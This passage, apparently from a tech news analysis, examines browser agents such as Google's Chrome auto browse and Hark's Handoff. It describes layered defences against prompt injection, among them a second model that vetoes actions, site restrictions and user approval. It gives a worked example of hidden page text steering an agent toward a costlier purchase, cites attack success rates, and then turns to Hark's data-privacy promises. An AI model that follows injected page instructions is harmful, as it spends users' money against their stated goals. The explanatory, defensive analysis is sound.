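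Makers combine several defences because none is reliable by itself. The day before Hark's preview, Berschadski described three that Google uses for auto browse:

- A second model checks each proposed action against the user's original goal and can veto it. It receives only a summary of the action, so text on the page can't easily mislead it too.
- Chrome limits the agent to websites that are relevant to the task. An agent that an attacker has misled on a shopping site can't then open the user's bank.
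- The agent keeps its log and stops for approval before important actions, so the user has a chance to step in.

These defences should work well against an attack that makes the agent do something unrelated to the errand, but they are weaker when the attack stays close to the request. Suppose the user asks for the cheapest detergent, and text on the page leads the agent to choose an expensive one. Adding detergent to a basket fits the user's goal and the shop is a permitted site, so only the user can stop the purchase, by refusing to approve it. A user who hasn't seen the cheaper bottle will probably approve.

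Google doesn't say in the article how often attacks get past these defences. It runs automated attacks against Chrome and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding a way past the defences, which suggests it expects some weaknesses to remain.

In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, the success rate of attacks fell from almost a quarter to 0.3% or less within a year as defences improved. But an attacker can easily try many times. If 10,000 agents visited a page with a hidden instruction and 0.3% followed it, the attack would succeed 30 times. Attackers can also change their methods once they know which attacks a defence blocks.

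Those results don't apply to Handoff, which uses a different model and may have different safeguards. Hark's press release contains no results for prompt injection. The test scores in it measure how often Handoff completes errands, and an agent could do very well on them while being easy to mislead.

### Hark's promises on data and the questions left from August

Wong reports that, with the October release, Hark promised never to sell users' data or share it with advertisers, and said that users could delete it at any time. 何 reports that Hark wants to complete tasks for its users rather than build advertising profiles of them. These commitments matter because a list of someone's meals, trips and purchases would be valuable to advertisers.

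The promises, as Wong reports them, don't cover Hark's own use of the data. Recordings of real errands would be excellent training data for a model that predicts clicks, so users have good reason to ask whether Hark trains on theirs and whether its staff can view them. Even if Hark deletes its own copy of an order, DoorDash will still have one, and a message to a candidate will stay in the candidate's inbox.

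何 also writes that Hark Pro's design emphasises computing on the user's own device to protect privacy. That doesn't fit Handoff, which uses a separate computer, according to Hark's press release. Wong and Vargas both place that computer in the cloud. Other parts of Hark Pro may run on the device, but users should assume that the pages Handoff opens, and their contents, pass through Hark's servers.

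In August, VentureBeat singled out the security of data on these computers as critical for businesses, and Hark promised details at the release. Enterprise DNA, which trains companies to use AI, pointed out that Hark had not explained how a company's security team should treat a virtual machine with access to an employee's sessions, passwords and connected accounts. It thought most businesses would need an answer before using Handoff for real work.

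The October release made this more pressing, because many of the uses 何 lists involve work accounts: replying to emails, approving expenses and planning business trips. Google lets employers apply the same access rules to an agent in Chrome as to the employee using it, and block attempts to send confidential data to public AI models. Those controls work inside a browser the employer manages. If an employee logs in to a work account on Hark's computer instead, the session is outside that browser, and the employer may not know about it.

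Wong's article on release day included Hark's promises about selling and deleting data, but not the technical details Hark had promised in August. More than three weeks later, when the Mac app came out, Vargas still thought Hark's account permissions "deserve a closer look".
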